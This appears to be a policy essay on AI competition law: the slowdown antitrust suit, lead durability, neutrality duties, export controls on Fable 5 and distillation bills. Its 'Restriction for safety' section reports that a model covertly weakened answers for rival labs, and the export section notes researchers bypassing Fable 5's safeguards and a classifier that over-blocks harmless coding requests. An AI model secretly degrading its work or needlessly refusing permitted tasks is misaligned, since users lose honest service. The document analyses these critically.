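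Four chatbot subscribers applied similar reasoning to the leading AI companies in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit filed in September 2026. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of agreeing to improve their models more slowly, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the complaint, Elon Musk replied within about an hour that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right path.

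The subscribers also allege that a working group of company representatives had been meeting since July. But they rely mainly on the executives' public statements, which is unusual in a case of this kind. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points to two of these statements. Amodei wrote that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would not wait for one.

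So (2026) reports in *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* that the subscribers object to rival companies promising one another to hold back. They accept that any of the companies may slow down by itself for safety reasons, and they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

A court would first have to decide whether the executives promised anything. "I agree" can be an opinion about policy or the acceptance of an offer. Altman's commitment to the first step is the subscribers' best evidence, but OpenAI could answer that it would have taken that step regardless of what the others did. The subscribers must also show harm. They argue that people are overcharged when they pay the same monthly price for a model that improves more slowly. If the alleged agreement made a $20 subscription worth only $18, for example, the overcharge would be $2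 a month, which antitrust law would triple to $6. But they concede that no effect on the companies' products is visible yet. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court set its first conference for December 23.

If the subscribers prove an agreement, the companies could struggle to defend it. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, written before the suit, that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering their reasons. A safety defence may fail even if a court considers it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, and that a pause would be easier to defend if each laboratory contracted separately with an outside auditor. A law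 requiring the pause would largely remove the problem.

The companies are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption for now. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would support one, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. Whether such talks need new government guidance was still in dispute in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to several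 contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

The distinction between independent and joint decisions also applies to refusing customers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share information to detect distillation. If one warns the others about a network of false accounts and each then decides independently what to do, a plaintiff would have little basis for a claim. If they agreed not to sell to a new laboratory, it could sue them under Section 1 of the Sherman Act without proving that any one of them had a monopoly, so its claim would be stronger than one against a single provider that refused to sell to it.

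### What would make a lead last

A provider could impose much heavier restrictions if it stayed well ahead for years. Epoch AI's scores show that leads were short in 2026. While leads stay short, a customer that dislikes its supplier's terms can expect a comparable model from another provider within months, and may prefer waiting to accepting a burdensome restriction.

A lead lasts only if the leader improves at least as fast as its competitors. If it gained 20 index points a year and they gained 14, its lead would grow by 12 points in two years, which is about ten months of their progress. AI that speeds up AI research could produce such a difference, but only if it helps the leader more than the others. When several companies have equally good research models, they all speed up and the gap stays roughly the same.

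The leader could create that inequality by keeping its best model for its own staff. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz predicted in April 2026 that only the companies that make the most powerful models would eventually have access to them, and that everyone else would get smaller versions distilled from them, according to The Decoder. Casado is an investor in Cursor and sits on its board, so he is not a neutral observer, but his prediction follows from a plausible incentive. A provider that earns more from its own coding tool and research than from API sales gains little by selling competitors access to its best model.

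Keeping the model back would weaken the provider's hold over its remaining API customers, because they compare only the models they can buy. Suppose the provider has a model worth $10 million to a customer but sells only an older one worth $9 million, the same as its competitor's. At equal prices, it can impose restrictions that cost the customer up to $0.4 million, the cost of switching, down from $1.4 million. In exchange, the provider gains an advantage over customers whose products compete with its own. The coding-tool firm, for example, would have to compete with a tool that runs on a better model than the firm can buy from anyone.

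Withholding its best model is risky for a provider while competitors are close behind. If Anthropic did this and OpenAI sold an equally good model, Anthropic would lose customers and the revenue that pays for its next model. The risk falls as the provider's lead grows. It would also fall if every leading provider withheld its best model, which would not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act if each decided separately.

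A shortage of computing power could also protect a leader. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A competitor with an excellent model but no spare capacity can't take on a large new customer, whatever its published price. If the coding-tool firm needs enough computing power for a million programmers, it may have fewer alternatives than a small firm that could switch providers in an afternoon. A large customer can reduce this risk by reserving capacity with a second provider, but it pays for capacity it may never use.

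Higher switching costs would let a provider impose tighter restrictions even if its model didn't improve. In the example where the models are worth $10 million and $9 million, raising the switching cost from $0.4 million to $3 million means the customer will accept a restriction that costs it up to $4 million, rather than $1.4 million. A provider could raise switching costs by storing years of a customer's work history in a form that other models can't use, or by supplying both the model and the software that runs the customer's agents. Customers can resist by keeping their own records and regularly testing a second model, which are easiest to arrange before they depend on the first.

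## Whether AI providers should have to serve their rivals

Competition law requires a dominant provider to supply its rivals only in limited circumstances, which are especially limited in the United States. Some policy experts want a new law requiring AI providers to treat competing customers fairly. Others think providers will invest more if they can choose their customers, and Anthropic has argued that refusing to help some AI developers makes AI safer. In 2026 the US government began to restrict who may use American models, so a provider may have to turn away customers it would like to serve.

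### A duty not to discriminate

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposed barring providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. A provider could not cut off a customer because it "competes in other areas", slow competitors while prioritizing its own applications, or use its customers' data to copy their products. Wheeler once chaired the Federal Communications Commission, and the proposal resembles the rules American telephone companies have long had to follow.

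Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, had already published draft legislation that adapts one of those rules, from 1934. It would bar a provider from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated customers" in price, access, speed, reliability or model versions. The provider's own applications would count as customers, so its coding tool could not normally get a new model weeks before the coding-tool firm did. A provider also could not favour its affiliates when computing power was short, or charge customers for switching models or using several at once. It could still charge more for faster service on reasonable terms, and it would not have to serve companies controlled by a foreign adversary.

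The draft covers anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, regardless of size. It defines a foundation model so broadly that a bank's loan-default predictor would qualify if the bank sold access to it, so lawmakers would have to narrow the definition.

It is unclear whether either proposal would protect a customer that is building a rival model. Ramzanali and Wheeler write about applications, and the new laboratory competes with the provider in models, not in "other areas". But the draft law has no exception for rival model developers. Ramzanali and Rajan also accuse Anthropic of abusing its role as a gatekeeper by blocking xAI, which was using Claude to help build its own model. The laboratory could argue that its request to fix a bug is the same as any software company's. The provider would answer that a customer trying to replace its model is not in a similar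 situation, or that refusing to serve it is reasonable. The coding-tool firm would have much clearer protection.

The argument for neutrality is that AI start-ups depend on companies that have a reason to treat some of them worse than others. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so nearly all start-ups rent one, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies also sell applications and invest in some of their customers. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, and Ramzanali and Rajan see no legal barrier to OpenAI favouring Harvey over other legal AI start-ups. They prefer a general neutrality rule to antitrust lawsuits, which are slow and deal with one provider at a time.

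A neutrality rule is harder to justify because customers can often switch providers. Brookings adds that even if all three leading American providers refused to supply an application company, it could turn to cheap open-weight models from China. The rule might then create many disputes to prevent a harm that competition already limits.

Ramzanali and Rajan reply that frequent changes of leader don't protect start-ups. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a monopoly for a few months after a major release, and suggest that this could be riskier for application developers than an ordinary monopoly. That seems too strong, because a developer whose software works with several models can move to the new leader. But suddenly losing access to a model can do lasting damage to a start-up that needs three months to rebuild its product.

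Besanson and Celani answer the objection better. They would impose neutrality only on a provider that competes with its customers, can worsen their service without changing its prices, and has customers who could not leave without expensive rework or a measurable loss of quality. The leading providers already meet the first two conditions, so the duty would depend mainly on how hard it was for customers to switch. Their test would spare small providers and protect the coding-tool firm when it most needed protection, though a regulator might take months to gather the evidence.

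Neither version is likely to become law soon. Brookings supports a non-discrimination rule but doubts that Congress would pass one in the current political climate. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

### Freedom to refuse

Opponents of a duty to supply mainly argue that forced sharing discourages investment. Part of a provider's reward for developing a model is the freedom to use it in its own products and choose who else gets it.

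Abbott and Marar argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that forcing digital platforms to share training data with rivals would discourage companies from creating and improving both platforms and models, and that ordinary antitrust cases can deal with abuses as they arise. They also point out how quickly competitors catch up. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced better models.

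Whether a duty to serve rivals would prevent investment depends on how much it costs the provider. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and would earn $3 billion in profit from API sales and $2 billion from the provider's own applications. If serving rival applications on equal terms reduced the provider's application profits by $1.2 billion, the model would earn only $3.8 billion and the provider would not build it. But if rivals' payments for access added $500 million in profit, the model would earn $4.3 billion and would still be worth building.

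A duty to supply could also leave courts or agencies to set the terms. A neutrality rule lets the provider choose its own price as long as it charges everyone the same, but an agency would still have to supervise prices to stop a price squeeze. When the provider charges its own coding tool the API price, the money just moves from one part of the company to another. In the earlier price-squeeze example, the provider could truthfully say that it charged both coding tools $18 a month per user, although its $20 retail price left its rival with a loss. The agency would have to examine whether the provider's tool could survive on those terms.

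The most serious objection to this position is that application companies invest too. Besanson and Celani cite a pattern that regulators call "open early / closed late", in which a provider attracts developers with generous access, then tightens its terms once they depend on it. A start-up that expects its supplier to copy or cut off any successful product has less reason to build one.

Defenders of the present law can reply that customers may negotiate guarantees and that a provider with a bad reputation will lose business. This is reasonable for a large company, but not for a start-up that has to accept standard terms. The investment argument is much more convincing when the customer is a rival laboratory rather than an application company. Both pay a price that the provider chose, but a laboratory that succeeds can take sales from every part of the provider's business.

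### Restriction for safety

Anthropic defended Claude Fable 5's limits on frontier AI development partly on safety grounds, saying it did not want to speed up a laboratory with weaker safeguards. This argument holds only if the laboratory cannot get similar help elsewhere and Anthropic will use its own lead more safely than the laboratory would.

Goldman reported sharp criticism of the policy's first version, which weakened answers without telling the user. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If people come to believe that, they may also dismiss sincere warnings.

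Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. In his view, the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, thought the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety".

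Anthropic could reply that a policy can serve its commercial interests and still reduce risk. The company also stopped hiding the limits within a day, which met part of Ball's complaint. But that doesn't address Howard's objection, since Anthropic's own researchers still have a tool that their competitors lack. The limits that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 address that objection better, provided that its staff don't use a separate version without them.

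Anthropic's contract fits the safety argument poorly. A restriction meant for safety would depend on how careful a laboratory is, but the competing-use clause excludes cautious and reckless competitors alike. Anthropic could make its reasoning more credible by offering full access to any laboratory that passed an independent safety review, even a direct rival. The benefit of refusing access also shrinks as good open-weight models become available, because a laboratory with poor safeguards can download one.

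### When governments require restriction

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

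According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. It had nothing to do with rival models. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so ordinary customers ended up with a more restricted model.

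The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had often sent private letters restricting sales of chips to particular buyers, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

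Federal action against distillation comes closer to what providers want. In an April 23 memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that he promised to share information with American companies and consider penalties, but imposed none.

In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 was released, so it is unclear how much of K3's ability could have come from it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for such conduct. China's commerce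 ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Congress has considered a stronger measure, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Under it, officials would identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. The president could also freeze their property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in April, but in mid-November Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to enact it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A milder bipartisan bill from October would direct a federal standards agency to define distillation attacks and write voluntary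 guidance on preventing them, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

The stronger bill's definition of an attack includes extracting a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model in breach of terms that specifically prohibit this. Training that complies with the terms is not an attack, so a provider could change what the law treats as an attack by editing its own contract terms. If the legal-software firm were British and trained its classifier on SpaceXSI's outputs without permission, it would arguably meet the definition, because the bill can reach foreign companies outside China and Russia. It would not meet the definition if it trained the same classifier on OpenAI's outputs and kept it in-house. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim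 but wants changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

### How a mandate changes the provider's position

If the government requires a provider to refuse a customer, the provider no longer needs an enforceable contract to do so. Sanctions can also apply to a laboratory that never accepted the provider's terms, such as one that bought model outputs from a broker. A customer would struggle to claim a right to supply under American antitrust law, because obeying an export order is a legitimate reason to refuse. A European court might give an American order less weight, which could leave a dominant provider with a duty to supply under European law and a duty to refuse under American law.

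Penalties would also deter more effectively (premise 4). In the earlier example, only a loss above $100 million would deter the new laboratory. Losing its account would cost far less, but a foreign laboratory cut off from American chips and banks might lose much more. The provider would still have to detect the forbidden use (premise 3). Just Security argues that uncertainty about antitrust law is limiting what AI companies tell one another about attacks, and recommends official guidance like American regulators' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information.

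A mandate also takes decisions away from the provider. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw its best models from customers it wanted to keep. The export order and the distillation bill apply to foreigners, so neither would help a provider stop an American rival. The government can also require supply. President Trump signed a memorandum in June that requires vendors to get government approval before they disable or degrade AI systems that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

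### Remedies short of a duty to supply

Lawmakers could reduce the harm to customers without making providers serve everyone. The least burdensome remedy is disclosure. Ramzanali and Rajan would require providers to publish their prices, their reasons for refusing service and their rules for prioritizing customers in an easily accessible place on their websites. Anthropic first described Fable 5's hidden limits in a 319-page system card, which would probably not meet that requirement. Disclosure lets customers plan for a restriction or choose another supplier, but it doesn't prevent the provider from imposing the restriction.

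Notice before a cut-off gives a customer time to move. Suppose the coding-tool firm earns $200 million a year, needs 90 days to switch models, and loses a fifth of its revenue between the cut-off and the end of the switch. It would lose about $9 million with the five days' notice that Windsurf got, and about $1.5 million with the 76 days that OpenAI proposed for Cursor. A notice rule would need an exception for fraud, since people running networks of false accounts would use the extra time to collect more outputs. With that exception, the rule would burden providers little and help application companies a great deal.

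Outside audits could find discrimination that customers can't see. Besanson and Celani would have auditors compare the service a provider gives its own applications with what similar customers get, allowing for region, demand and price tier. They suggest investigating any gap above about 15% that persists for a week. If the provider's coding tool got 95% of its answers within 2 seconds and a rival's got 95% within 2.5 seconds, the provider would have to explain the 25% gap. There might be a good reason, such as the provider running its tool on computers close to the model. A speed test wouldn't reveal weaker answers, so auditors would also need to compare results on identical tasks. They could also review a sample of requests blocked for safety, to check whether the provider was stopping dangerous work or just competitors.

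The most drastic remedy is separation, which would bar a company from owning both a frontier model and the applications that run on it. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a March 2026 paper that recommends a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Separation would remove the provider's reason to favour its own coding tool. But Brookings opposes keeping model developers out of applications, because their skills benefit customers, especially in coding. The boundary would also be hard to draw, since ChatGPT is itself an application that runs on OpenAI's models. Nor would separation help the new laboratory, because a company that sold only models would have even more reason to refuse to help a competitor build one.
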